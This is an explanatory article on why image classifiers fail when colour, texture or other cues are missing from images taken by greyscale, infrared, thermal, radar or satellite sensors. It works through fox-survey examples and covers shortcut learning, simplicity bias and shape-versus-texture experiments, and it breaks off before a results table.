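# How image classifiers fail when colour, texture or other cues are missing from their input

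## What a camera records and what a classifier learns from it

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as cat or dog, wheat or maize, pedestrian or lamp post. Engineers collect thousands of labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its answers match the labels, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. Wildlife surveys, security cameras, driver-assistance systems and crop maps all rely on image classifiers.

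A classifier can fail on pictures taken with a different device, or in worse conditions, than the pictures it was trained on. For example, it may have learned to separate two animals by the colour of their fur, which a night camera does not record. Some of the resulting errors are unavoidable because nothing left in the picture distinguishes the animals, but a classifier trained on night pictures would have avoided others by using the animals' outlines. Telling these two kinds of error apart requires some knowledge of what an image is, what a classifier computes from it and what each kind of sensor measures.

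### Images as grids of numbers

*Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Farias and Ramakrishnan, 2024) describes a greyscale image as a grid of numbers, one for each point (pixel), from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour image has three such grids, for red, green and blue. Each grid is called a channel, or a band in satellite work, and records light or other radiation in one range of wavelengths. A colour picture of 800 by 600 pixels, the example in Krishna's *Image Classification* (2026), therefore contains 1,440,000 numbers.

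Those numbers depend on the object's material and colour, the light falling on it, and the camera. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) divides the camera's work into four steps. Light enters, a sensor converts it into an electrical signal, the camera's circuits process that signal (reducing noise, correcting the colour balance), and the camera produces the finished image. Processing can make a picture look better, but it cannot recover information missing from the sensor's signal.

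Most colour cameras have a mosaic of red, green and blue filters over the sensor, so each point measures only one of the three colours. Software then estimates the other two from neighbouring points, as explained in *Color conversions*, a manual page for the widely used image-processing library OpenCV. Two thirds of the colour values in such a photograph are therefore estimates, even if it was taken in good daylight.

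### From numbers to a class and a confidence

A classifier is a mathematical function. It takes the pixel values and a set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and returns a score for each class. In the simplest version every pixel value has its own weight. Krishna's lecture works through an image of four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2, for which the "cat" score is

0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 + 1.1 = −96.8.

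Another set of weights gives "dog" a score of 437.9, which is higher than the score for "cat". Training changes the weights a little at a time so that the correct class tends to get the highest score on the labelled images. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. Each weight multiplies the number at its position in the input, whether that number stands for brightness, heat or nothing.

A further step, called softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%. The largest probability is the classifier's confidence in its answer. Confidence is calibrated if answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Softmax confidence may not be calibrated, because softmax only guarantees that the probabilities of the listed classes add up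 to 100%, even for a picture of pure noise.

Real classifiers put many layers of calculation between the pixels and the scores. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small grids of weights across the image. Each grid responds to a local pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, and later layers combine these responses into larger patterns. ResNet-50, a CNN with 50 layers, is used in many experiments.

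A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels on a side, and converts each patch into a list of numbers. A calculation called attention then mixes information between patches, so opposite corners of the image can affect each other from the first layer. A CNN usually needs several layers to connect them.

Vision-language models, such as Google's Gemini models, train on images and text together and answer questions about an image in words. CLIP, an older related model, only scores how well a caption fits an image. It works as a classifier if the captions are the names of the classes.

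### Colour, texture and shape

A cue is any property of an image that helps to tell one class from another. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, define the ones that matter most here:

- Colour is the hue of a surface, regardless of where it lies in the picture. It separates a ripe tomato from an unripe one.
- Texture is fine surface detail and repeated pattern. Stripes separate a zebra from a horse.
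- Local shape is the form of a part, such as the spout of a teapot.
- Global shape is the outline of the whole object, such as the silhouette of a sailing boat.

Local and global shape differ in scale. Cutting a photograph of a teapot into nine tiles and shuffling them destroys the outline, but the spout may survive inside one tile. With 36 tiles, the spout is probably in pieces too. Burgert and colleagues use both grids in their tests. The line between local shape and texture is less clear. A single feather is a part, but a wing full of feathers is close to a texture, so experiments that claim to remove one and keep the other deserve a careful look.

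The most useful cue depends on the task. Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition* that texture distinguishes a zebra from a horse, but shape is needed to distinguish a zebra from a car painted with zebra stripes. In their analysis, colour mattered most for a collection of bird species, and shape for recognising boats among other vehicles. The effect of a missing cue therefore depends on which classes the user needs to separate, and overall accuracy without colour can fall only slightly even when accuracy on a few classes falls a lot.

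### What different sensors keep

The table shows which cues usually remain in each kind of image. It assumes that the image is sharp and that the sensor received enough of the light or other radiation it measures.

| Image | Colour | Texture | Local shape | Global shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible colour | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Greyscale | Lost, except as differences in brightness | Mostly kept | Mostly kept | Mostly kept |
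| Near infrared at night | Lost | Altered; printed patterns may fade | Mostly kept | Kept |
| Thermal infrared | Lost | Mostly lost | Kept where parts differ in temperature | Kept where object and background differ in temperature |
| Radar | Lost | Replaced by roughness and grain | Mostly lost for small objects | Kept for large features, often distorted |
| Multi-band satellite | Kept, with added bands | Kept at the scale of fields and forests | Lost for small objects | Kept for large features |

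Greyscale is the easiest case to work out exactly. The usual conversion comes from television. ITU's *Studio encoding parameters of digital television* (2011), a standard from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, defines the brightness Y of a pixel as

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

where R, G and B are the red, green and blue values. OpenCV applies the same weights. Now take a red surface with the values (200, 0, 0) and a green one with the values (0, 102, 0). The red gives 0.299 × 200 = 59.8 and the green gives 0.587 × 102 = 59.9, and both round to 60. A classifier that told two objects apart by those colours can no longer do so. Nor can any other classifier, however good its training, unless the objects also differ in texture or shape.

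Many other colours merge in the same way. Three channels of 256 levels allow about 16.8 million colours, but greyscale has only 256 values, so on average some 65,000 colours share each grey. Which colours merge depends on the weights. A plain average of the three channels would turn the same red into 67 and the same green into 34, keeping them distinct, but would merge some colours that the television formula separates.

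Removing colour can also hide shape. A berry of that red has no visible outline against a leaf of that green in the greyscale picture. Black-and-white photographs are easy to read because most neighbouring surfaces differ in brightness, but fruit and foliage might not.

Near-infrared images look like greyscale photographs, but an object's brightness in them can differ from its brightness in visible light. Near infrared is radiation just beyond visible red. Most night-vision security and wildlife cameras light the scene with it and save the reflection as shades of grey. Many dyes and pigments are partly transparent at these wavelengths, so a coat's brightness in the image depends more on its fabric than on its dye, and a black coat can look pale. *Reflected infrared photography*, by Williams and Williams, shows a bag that is black in ordinary light but almost transparent in infrared, with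 the writing behind it legible. Amped Software, which sells tools for analysing video evidence, warns in its guide *Infrared* (2021) never to infer an object's colour from such footage. Outlines and limbs are generally visible within range of the camera's lamp.

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects emit because of their temperature, so it needs no lamp. Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues (2026) stress in *ThermEval*, a test of vision-language models on thermal images, that these images encode temperature instead of colour and texture. A red mug and a green mug at room temperature look much the same, but one filled with hot coffee stands out. A person is easy to see against a cold wall and may be hard to see against one near skin temperature. The purples and oranges of published thermal images are false colour. Software assigns each temperature a colour from a chosen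 scale, and another scale would give the same measurements different colours. Most public collections contain these false-colour versions, so a thermal image can have three full colour channels and still hold no information about the colours of the objects in it.

Imaging radar differs even more from a photograph. NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?* explains that the instrument sends out pulses of energy and records how much returns. Its wavelengths, from about a centimetre to a metre, are long enough to pass through cloud, and it works day and night because it supplies its own illumination, as NOAA's *Sea Surface Roughness* notes. Brightness in the image depends largely on roughness and geometry. Alaska Satellite Facility's *How do I interpret SAR images?* gives some rules of thumb: calm water looks black because it reflects the pulse away, rough ground looks brighter (and brighter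 again when wet), and buildings appear as bright spots because their corners return the pulse to the antenna. Steep mountains seem to lean towards the sensor, and the slopes behind them may be completely dark.

The fine grain of a radar image, called speckle, arises when objects too small for the instrument to separate scatter the pulse, so it is a poor substitute for the texture in a photograph. Radar images of the same forest can also record different parts of the trees, depending on the wavelength. A 3-centimetre pulse mostly reflects from the leaves at the top of a broadleaf forest, while one of about 23 centimetres reaches the branches and trunks.

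Multi-band satellites record wavelengths beyond the colours the eye can detect. NASA lists 13 bands for the camera on Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, centred on wavelengths from about 442 to 2,202 nanometres, while visible light ends at around 700. The extra bands help to separate kinds of vegetation, soil and water that look alike in a photograph, but the images lose fine details of shape. Four of the bands have pixels 10 metres across, six have 20-metre pixels and three have 60-metre pixels. The outline of a wheat field is still visible at that scale, but a car is smaller than a single pixel, so its shape cannot be recovered from any of the bands.

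### Absent, uninformative and replaced channels

A greyscale camera does not record red, green and blue separately, and a cheaper satellite may lack half the bands that a classifier's training images had. Most classifiers still require the full number of channels, so the operator has to fill in the missing ones. For greyscale images, the OpenCV conversion copies the single grey value into all three channels, so the red and the green of the earlier example both become (60, 60, 60). The result is a valid colour image, so the classifier accepts it and returns a class and a confidence without raising an error.

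A channel can also be present while the cue in it is uninformative. This happens when snow covers the road markings, fog or smoke scatters the light and blurs the picture, or night falls, even though the camera and file format are unchanged. Adjusting the camera settings only partly helps in the dark. According to Baek and colleagues, higher sensitivity adds noise, a longer exposure blurs anything that moves, and a wider lens opening leaves less of the scene in focus. An operator can learn about a missing band from a specification sheet months ahead, but may have less than an hour's warning of fog.

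A different measurement can also replace a channel, as when a thermal camera records heat where the training images recorded reflected light. The values are all still within the normal range, but they measure heat instead of light, so a weight that responded to bright surfaces now responds to warm ones.

Channels are usually absent or replaced because of a sensor shift, which means that the training images came from a different device or different settings than the images in use. A wildlife camera can have all of these problems at night. It records no colour, its grey values measure near infrared instead of visible light, and beyond the reach of its lamp they measure almost nothing. If a classifier is less accurate on the camera's night images, any of these problems could be a cause, and retraining on greyscale versions of daytime photographs would address only the missing colour.

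Deliberate attacks on classifiers are a separate problem. An attacker may calculate tiny changes to the pixels, or design a sticker, to produce a wrong answer, and a person can often still easily name the object in the altered picture. The errors that fog causes, by contrast, result from physics and the training data, and testers can measure them without having to anticipate what an attacker will do.

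Baek and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, in which the images change but the classes stay the same, from semantic shift, in which an object belongs to none of the training classes. A fox photographed in infrared is an example of covariate shift, and the correct label is still available to a classifier that has "fox" as a class. A wolf is an example of semantic shift if the only classes are fox, deer and badger, because none of these labels is correct even for a clear daylight photograph.

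## Why a classifier depends on one cue and what its absence does

Suppose a wildlife survey must tell grey foxes from red foxes and photographs equal numbers of each. In daytime pictures, colour indicates the right species 95% of the time. Shape, such as the proportions of the legs and muzzle, does so 80% of the time, and errors in the two cues are independent. These hypothetical percentages are enough to work out what happens when a classifier trained on the daytime pictures receives pictures from a night camera.

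### A worked example with two cues

An ideal classifier gives each cue a weight equal to its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that the cue is right divided by the chance that it is wrong:

colour: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94

shape: ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39

The classifier adds the weight of a cue that points to grey fox and subtracts the weight of one that points to red fox. A positive total means "grey fox". Colour's weight (2.94) is larger than shape's (1.39), so colour always determines the answer, and accuracy is 95%, the same as with colour alone. Shape affects only the confidence, which is 98.7% if the cues agree and 82.6% if they disagree.

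At night the camera records near infrared instead of colour. The image file still has three channels, but they all hold the same values, so every fox looks grey. The classifier therefore always adds 2.94 in favour of grey fox. Shape can never outweigh that, so the classifier always answers "grey fox", which is right for half the animals. Its confidence is 98.7% for half the pictures and 82.6% for the other half, an average of about 91%. A classifier that gave colour no weight would be right 80% of the time, which is the best any classifier could do with only shape to go on.

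The best accuracy that any classifier could reach falls from 95% to 80%, and this fall is information loss. The further fall from 80% to 50% is avoidable loss, because training a classifier for night pictures would prevent it.

Nobody knows the best achievable accuracy on real photographs with a cue removed, so researchers usually estimate it by training a second classifier on such images and measuring its accuracy. If a better classifier is possible, this estimate is too low, and some of the accuracy loss attributed to missing information could have been avoided.

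### Why training can leave a cue unused

Unlike the ideal classifier, which has learned about shape but gives colour more weight, a real classifier may not have learned about shape. The table gives accuracy in the fox example, with average confidence in brackets. A "neutral" value is evidence for neither species.

| Classifier | Colour present | Colour absent, neutral value | Colour absent, every fox grey |
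|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal weights for both cues | 95% (95%) | 80% (80%) | 50% (91%) |
| Learned colour only | 95% (95%) | 50% (50%) | 50% (95%) |
| Learned shape only | 80% (80%) | 80% (80%) | 80% (80%) |

Testing on more daytime photographs would not show whether a classifier had learned both cues or only colour, since its accuracy would be 95% either way. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test images resembling the training images but fails under other conditions. They trained a small network on pictures of stars and moons in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions, and its accuracy fell to chance when the objects moved. Using shape or counting white pixels would have worked just as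 well in training, so nothing in the training pictures favoured one rule over another. By this definition, fur colour is a shortcut for a survey that also runs at night, but a good rule for one that runs only by day.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, argue that training favours the simplest rule. They count a cue as simpler when the boundary that best separates the classes has fewer straight pieces. The boundary needs one piece if all the examples of one class lie to the left of the other class, and four if the two classes alternate in five bands.

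In one of their experiments, a simple cue indicated the correct class 95% of the time and several complex cues indicated it every time. Networks trained with all the cues reached about 95% accuracy on new examples. Accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers shuffled the simple cue between examples, but didn't change when they shuffled the complex ones. The same kinds of network reached 100% when trained without the simple cue, so the complex cues were enough to classify every example and the whole fall to 50% was avoidable.

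Shah and colleagues got a similar result with pictures that stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 on a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard networks, including ResNet-50, relied entirely on the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone. Swapping the vehicles did not lower the networks' confidence. Shah and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer learns a much larger weight for a simple cue than for an equally reliable complex one. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later treated the idea more rigorously for the same type of network.

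A clean digit is a much easier cue than anything in most photographs, so this experiment is an extreme case. The networks may also retain information that their answers don't reflect. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) used the same digit-and-vehicle pictures and, after isolating the networks' most important components, found attention to the vehicles. Still, the bias seems to extend beyond artificial pictures and older designs. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that networks classifying textures relied on a few broad, gradual patterns of brightness, although the fine detail was more predictive. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes recent work in which transformers, a newer design, preferred simple rules so strongly that they failed to learn from some noisy data.

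A classifier may come to depend on one cue partly because of how training measures error. The error is usually cross-entropy, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. With two classes, the gradient of this error with respect to the classifier's score has size 1 − *p*, so it is ten times as large for a picture with *p* = 0.5 as for one with *p* = 0.95. Once the classifier has used colour to reach 0.95 on most of the fox pictures, those pictures contribute little to learning shape.

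*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues formally defined one cue as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens if two cues of unequal strength interact during training. The proof covers classification into two classes by networks so wide that a linear approximation describes them well.

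Starvation can be incomplete, because foxes with misleading colours still have a low *p* and keep pushing the classifier to learn something else. But a large network can memorise those pictures instead. This probably happened in Shah and colleagues' experiment with the 95% cue, where accuracy was at least 98% on the training examples but about 95% on new ones.

Pezeshki and colleagues tested ordinary training on coloured handwritten digits, where the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9. Colour agreed with the label in 80% or 90% of the training images, but pointed to the wrong class in 90% of the test images. Accuracy was 91.1% in training and 23.7% on the test images. A network trained on greyscale versions reached 73.0%, close to the maximum of 75% (a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong). The 23.7% does not estimate accuracy on images from a greyscale camera, because a reversed cue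 can push accuracy well below chance, whereas a missing one more typically leaves the classifier guessing.

Frequency matters as well as simplicity. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed a linear network trained on groups of images that share a cue. If the groups are sufficiently distinct, the final weight of each cue has the size

*w* = π*m* / (σ² + π*m*²)

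where π is the group's share of the training images, *m* is the distance of its centre from zero, and σ² is the average scatter within groups. With *m* and σ² both equal to 1, a cue in 40% of the images gets a weight of 0.29 and one in 4% gets 0.04. If the images in each group were almost identical, the two weights would be nearly equal. Lim and colleagues also found that the preference for common cues can survive a remedy proposed by Pezeshki and colleagues, which penalises large scores.

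Would more training images help? Geirhos and colleagues doubted it, because large collections contain shortcuts too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a more conditional answer. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels, whose length is

bits to describe the rule + number of images × extra bits per image for its errors.

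A complicated rule saves bits overall only if there are enough images. In the fox example, adding shape to colour saves about 0.056 bits per image. If describing shape takes 1,000 bits, the savings exceed that after about 18,000 images. In a collection without colour, shape saves 0.28 bits per image, so about 3,600 images are enough.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on digits with misleading colours and found that networks did switch from colour to shape as the training set grew. Across their experiments, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. More data could also do harm, because with enough images networks switched from shape to an intricate watermark that predicted the label better but would not be reliable elsewhere. The theory assumes that each rule uses separate cues, and real networks switched gradually instead of all at once.

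The training procedure may also affect which cue a classifier depends on. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) derives that updating the weights after small random batches of images favours reliable cues, while using all the images at once favours shortcuts. But in experiments by Shah and colleagues, classifiers still relied on the simple cue across a range of batch sizes.

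### How software encodes a missing cue

The avoidable loss in the fox example depends on which number replaces the missing colour value. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, note that a deleted input may be known to be unavailable, take random values or be stuck at a constant. A classifier can adjust for an input that is marked as missing, but it treats a constant like any other measurement.

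Zero is a common value for filling in a missing channel, but its effect depends on when it is inserted. In a raw image, zero means no light, so filling the red channel with zeros turns a white wall cyan. Many programs subtract each channel's training average before classification, and after that step zero means the average value.

The average colour is often a safer choice, but it is not always neutral. If one species is either very pale or very dark and the other is medium brown, the average of all their colours may be medium brown, which is strong evidence for the second species. Copying a grey value into all three channels can also favour one class. It may be neutral between red and green apples, but it favours grey foxes over red ones.

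Averaging over the missing value avoids choosing a constant. The classifier works out its answer for each colour the fox might have had and weights the answers by how likely those colours are, given the shape. If the shape points to grey fox, the colour would have agreed 77% of the time, so the probability of grey fox is

0.77 × 98.7% + 0.23 × 17.4% = 80%.

This is the correct confidence for shape alone. Giving both colours equal weight would produce 58%, which is too low, although the classifier would still pick the right species as often as before. Choosing the right weights requires knowing how colour and shape are correlated.

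Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Risk-Controlled Correction for Frozen Multimodal Models under Missing Modalities*. If a classifier's predictions from the full input are correct, averaging them over cases that share the remaining inputs gives the best possible prediction from those remaining inputs. In tests on drug data and wearable sensors, this method matched one that used true labels when the full-input model was 83% to 93% accurate, but lost most of the benefit when the model was 55% to 61% accurate.

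Pham and colleagues also separate error that correction can remove from the rest, a distinction similar to the one between avoidable loss and information loss. They call the removable part the Bayes gap, which is the difference between a model's probabilities and the best probabilities anyone could compute from the available inputs. A classifier that picks the right species with the wrong confidence has a Bayes gap but no avoidable loss of accuracy. To show that we can infer little about an error's cause from its size, they built 12 artificial problems on which the uncorrected model was always about 65% accurate. Correction raised accuracy by 11 percentage points where the model's bias caused most of the errors, but did not raise it where the inputs were ambiguous.

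Their results on real data varied as widely. On recordings from body-worn sensors, some of them disconnected, correction raised a standard accuracy score from 0.563 to 0.753. For recognising emotions in recorded conversations, it raised accuracy only from 0.680 to 0.690. Corrections fitted to one pattern of missing inputs made predictions worse on average when the researchers reused them for another pattern. A correction that works for missing colour may therefore not work for a missing infrared band.

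The absence of a cue can be informative. A greyscale picture from a wildlife camera probably means that it is night, which makes nocturnal species more likely. *Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) explains that using patterns of missing values can improve predictions, but may distort them if values go missing for different reasons in use than during development. This would happen if the cameras were replaced with models that recorded only greyscale, day and night. Predictions that ignore the pattern are less accurate in stable conditions but unaffected by the change. Hiding additional values during training can help prepare a model for unknown patterns. *MIRRAMS* (2025) does this for tables of data, and channel dropout applies the same idea to images.

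### The same picture can need a different answer

In learning theory, covariate shift often means that the images change but the correct answer for any given image, or its probability, stays the same. This is stricter than requiring only that the classes stay the same. Mohri, in *Advanced Machine Learning*, lists this stricter condition among those for correcting a biased training sample. If it holds, and every kind of image that occurs in use could also occur in the training data, engineers can correct for the shift by giving more weight to training images that resemble those in use.

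A missing cue can change the best answer even when the training data cover every image that the new sensor produces. For example, a daytime picture of a grey animal with the shape of a red fox probably shows a grey fox with an unusual build, and the chance that it shows a red fox is only 17%. At night every fox looks grey, so colour doesn't help to tell the two species apart, and the chance that a picture with the same pixel values shows a red fox is 80%.

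Giving more weight to grey-looking daytime photographs would therefore not help, because most of them show grey foxes and the extra weight would strengthen the link between a grey picture and that species. The classifier needs either labelled night pictures or some signal that colour is missing. Training on greyscale versions of all the daytime photographs would also work in this simplified example, because it removes colour from both species.

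### Training for the worst deletion

Globerson and Roweis proposed a way to prepare for missing inputs without predicting which ones will be missing. Their method is a minimax: it minimises the error under the most harmful deletion. It looks for the weights **w** that minimise

½‖**w**‖² + *C* Σ max [1 − *y* **w**·**x**′]₊

where **x**′ is a training example with up to *K* of its values set to zero and *y* is +1 or −1 for the two classes. The maximum is over all permitted deletions, and the sum is over the training examples. The bracket is the hinge loss, which is zero if the score has the correct sign and a size of at least 1. The first term discourages large weights, and *C* sets the balance. For any given weights, the worst deletion removes the *K* values that contribute most to the correct answer, so a classifier that relies on a few inputs suffers most.

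The fox example shows how minimax training can lower accuracy when no cue is missing. Suppose that each cue has the value +1 or −1, or zero if deleted, and that the penalty on large weights is negligible. Ordinary training with the hinge loss then gives colour a weight of 1 and shape a weight of 0, so the classifier is 95% accurate by day and 50% accurate without colour. Minimax training with *K* = 1 gives both cues a weight of 1, which raises accuracy without colour to 80%. But the cues have opposite values in 23% of daytime pictures, so their scores cancel. If the classifier settles these ties at random, its daytime accuracy falls to 87.5%.

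That loss of accuracy is avoidable. In this case, the log-odds weights would give 95% accuracy by day and 80% at night, because zero is neutral for them. Minimax training loses more accuracy because it prepares for the worst deletion for each picture separately.

Globerson and Roweis compared their minimax classifier with a support vector machine, a standard classifier that uses the hinge loss. They trained both to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits, using only 50 pictures of each digit. As they deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels, the minimax classifier's error rose more slowly than the support vector machine's. On one collection of emails, the minimax classifier filtered spam better even with nothing deleted, presumably because spreading the weight across features reduced overfitting to a small training set. So the minimax classifier does not always lose accuracy on complete inputs,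 at least when training data are scarce.

When a sensor band is missing, the same values disappear from every image, which makes the problem more regular than the one Globerson and Roweis solved. They describe a version of their method for this case, but it is practical only if the number of possible deletions is small enough to check them all. A crop classifier that takes one value from each of Sentinel-2's 13 bands can lose three bands in only 286 ways, whereas the pixels of a photograph can be deleted in far too many ways to check.

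### Limits on what theory can promise for a new sensor

Domain adaptation is the study of classifiers that train on one kind of data and work on another. Its best-known guarantee comes from Ben-David and colleagues, who published it in 2006 and extended it in 2010. In the form given by Tian (2024), it says that with high probability

*R*₀(ĥ) ≤ min *R*₁(*h*) + 2*C*√(*V*/*n*₁) + E|*f*₁ − *f*₀| + *d*

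The left side is the trained classifier's error rate on the new sensor. The first term on the right is the lowest error rate that any classifier of the same type could reach on the old sensor. The second term accounts for limited training data, where *V* measures how flexible that type of classifier is, *n*₁ is the number of training images and *C* is a constant. E|*f*₁ − *f*₀| is the average difference between the correct labelling rules for the two sensors. *d* is the total variation distance between the two collections of images, which is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap.

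The last term makes the bound uninformative here. A night camera's files have equal red, green and blue values at every pixel, and an ordinary colour photograph almost never does. The two collections barely overlap, so *d* is close to 1 and the bound only limits the error rate to about 100%. That limit holds for every classifier, including one that uses shape and works equally well day and night, so it can't show whether a particular classifier will fail.

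Another version of the bound replaces *d* with a measure of the differences that classifiers of the chosen type can detect. This helps if those classifiers are not sensitive to the change of sensor, but a flexible network can easily learn to tell greyscale from colour.

The bound is more useful for choosing what to give the classifier. If the fox survey reduced every picture to shape, the day and night collections would match and the labelling rules would agree. Apart from the allowance for limited data, the guaranteed error rate would then be 20%, the best anyone could achieve at night. However, the daytime error rate would rise from 5% to 20%. Converting the daytime photographs to greyscale is a less drastic way to make the collections more alike, although the differences in brightness between visible light and near infrared would remain.

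## Experiments that separate shape from texture in photographs

An ordinary photograph of a cat shows fur, ears, an outline and a colour together, so a correct answer does not reveal which of them the classifier used. Since 2018, researchers have tried to find out by putting conflicting shape and texture cues in the same picture, weakening one cue at a time, and presenting each cue alone. These methods have led to different conclusions about the same type of network, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes).

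### Shape against texture

The usual account of CNNs is that they combine edges into parts, such as wheels, and parts into whole objects. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this account against the possibility that surface texture matters more.

One experiment began with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck. People and four CNNs recognised nearly all of them, in colour or in greyscale. Turning the objects into black silhouettes lowered the networks' accuracy much more than people's, and the gap was wider for line drawings of the edges. But the networks were trained on ImageNet, which contains few silhouettes or line drawings, so they may have failed because the pictures were unfamiliar, not because the pictures lacked texture.

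The main experiment therefore used pictures with more natural detail, made by style transfer. This technique adjusts the pixels of a new picture to match two others, comparing all three by the responses they produce in an image-classifying network. The new picture must produce nearly the same responses as the first at each position, which preserves the layout of the first picture's contours. It must also match the second in how often different responses occur together, averaged over the whole image. Because this average ignores position, it captures the look of elephant skin without the outline of an elephant.

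Geirhos and colleagues took shapes from their 160 photographs and textures from 48 others, three per category. They combined these into five pictures for each of the 16 × 16 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in all. They excluded from the analysis the 80 pictures whose shape and texture came from the same category. All four networks had classified every source picture correctly, so a network that failed to recognise a cat's shape in a combined picture could recognise the cat in the original photograph.

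Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second, followed by visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions did not mention shape or texture, and told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The measure of shape bias is

shape bias = *n*ₛ / (*n*ₛ + *n*ₜ)

where *n*ₛ is the number of pictures named by their shape and *n*ₜ the number named by their texture. Answers that match neither do not count.

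People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% to 42.9% for the other three networks. In the best-known example, ResNet-50 classified an image of a tabby cat with elephant skin as "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence.

Some control experiments supported the result. A larger ResNet trained on a different collection of photographs showed a similar bias towards texture, and people still mostly named the shape when told to ignore it. However, the networks' texture bias was weaker for pictures made by cutting silhouettes out of sheets of texture instead of by style transfer.

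A preference for texture would fit the theory that training favours simple rules, because fine detail is enough to classify much of ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues report results for a modified ResNet-50 that uses only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, without information about how they fit together. The right class was among its top five answers for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for the standard network.

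### Training matters more than the type of network

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, used the same pictures to look for the cause. Their ordinary ResNet-50 named the shape in 11.7% of them and the texture in 48.4%, which gives a shape bias of

11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4) = 19.5%.

In the other 40% of pictures the network named neither, a large share for the formula to ignore.

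One cause of the networks' bias towards texture is random cropping, a routine step in training. Engineers usually train a network on random crops of each photograph, some covering as little as 8% of its area. A crop that small from a picture of a dog may contain only fur. When Hermann and colleagues used only centre crops, ResNet-50's shape bias rose to 28.4%.

They then altered the training photographs at random, a practice called augmentation. Distorting colours, blurring, adding noise and using larger crops raised the shape bias to 48.7%, and stronger alterations with longer training raised it to 62.2%. The share of pictures named by shape rose from 11.7% to 38.3%, so the network had both gained some ability to use shape and lost some of its response to texture. Accuracy rose from 22.4% to 30.5% on human-drawn sketches but fell from 76.6% to 71.1% on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

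Changing the network's design had less effect. A ResNet-50 with its convolutions replaced by a local form of attention had a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the standard version. Shape is also not especially hard for these networks to learn. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and an older CNN, AlexNet, on large letters made up of small copies of another letter. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

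Even a network that usually classifies images by texture retains information about shape. Hermann and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the responses in a late layer of ResNet-50, and it identified the shape in 66.2% of the conflict pictures and the texture in 80.9%, compared with 6.25% for guessing. If this shape information has little influence on the network's answer, retraining the last part of the network might be enough to make use of it.

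Hermann and colleagues also reanalysed the original data and found that people who were told to name the texture got it right only 14.2% of the time. This may be partly because people find it hard to ignore shape, but the textures in the pictures may also be hard to recognise. If so, the 95.9% figure partly reflects poor textures, and not only a human preference for shape.

### Removing one cue at a time

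Burgert and colleagues raised three objections to the design of the cue-conflict experiment:

- The textures contain more than texture. They keep the colours of their source pictures and often pieces of shape. The "bottle" texture, for instance, comes from a photograph of many bottles, so a network that answers "bottle" may have recognised the shape of one.
- Style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so texture fills more of the picture than shape does. This gives texture an advantage in networks that add up evidence from every position.
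- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the silhouettes of objects, which may have encouraged them to match shapes.

They also objected to what the experiment tests. When cues conflict, a classifier may follow one because it is conspicuous, even if it could manage without that cue. Style transfer is also hard to apply outside everyday photographs. According to *Rethinking how models "see"*, a news item from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where three of the researchers work, the study began as an attempt to compare classifiers of everyday photographs with classifiers of satellite images, which depend on different cues.

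The researchers instead suppressed cues. They took 50 ImageNet photographs for each of 16 categories and altered them in four ways. They cut each photograph into nine tiles and shuffled them to disrupt global shape, then did the same with 36 tiles to disrupt local shape too. To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths a cat's fur but mostly preserves the edge between the cat and the wall behind it. They removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale.

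Twenty people each saw one version of every photograph for 200 milliseconds. They chose from an alphabetical list of category names instead of icons, and could answer "not clear". The table gives relative accuracy for people and some of the 12 networks in the study. "Modern training" means more varied augmentation and 600 passes through the training photographs, compared with 100 for plain training.

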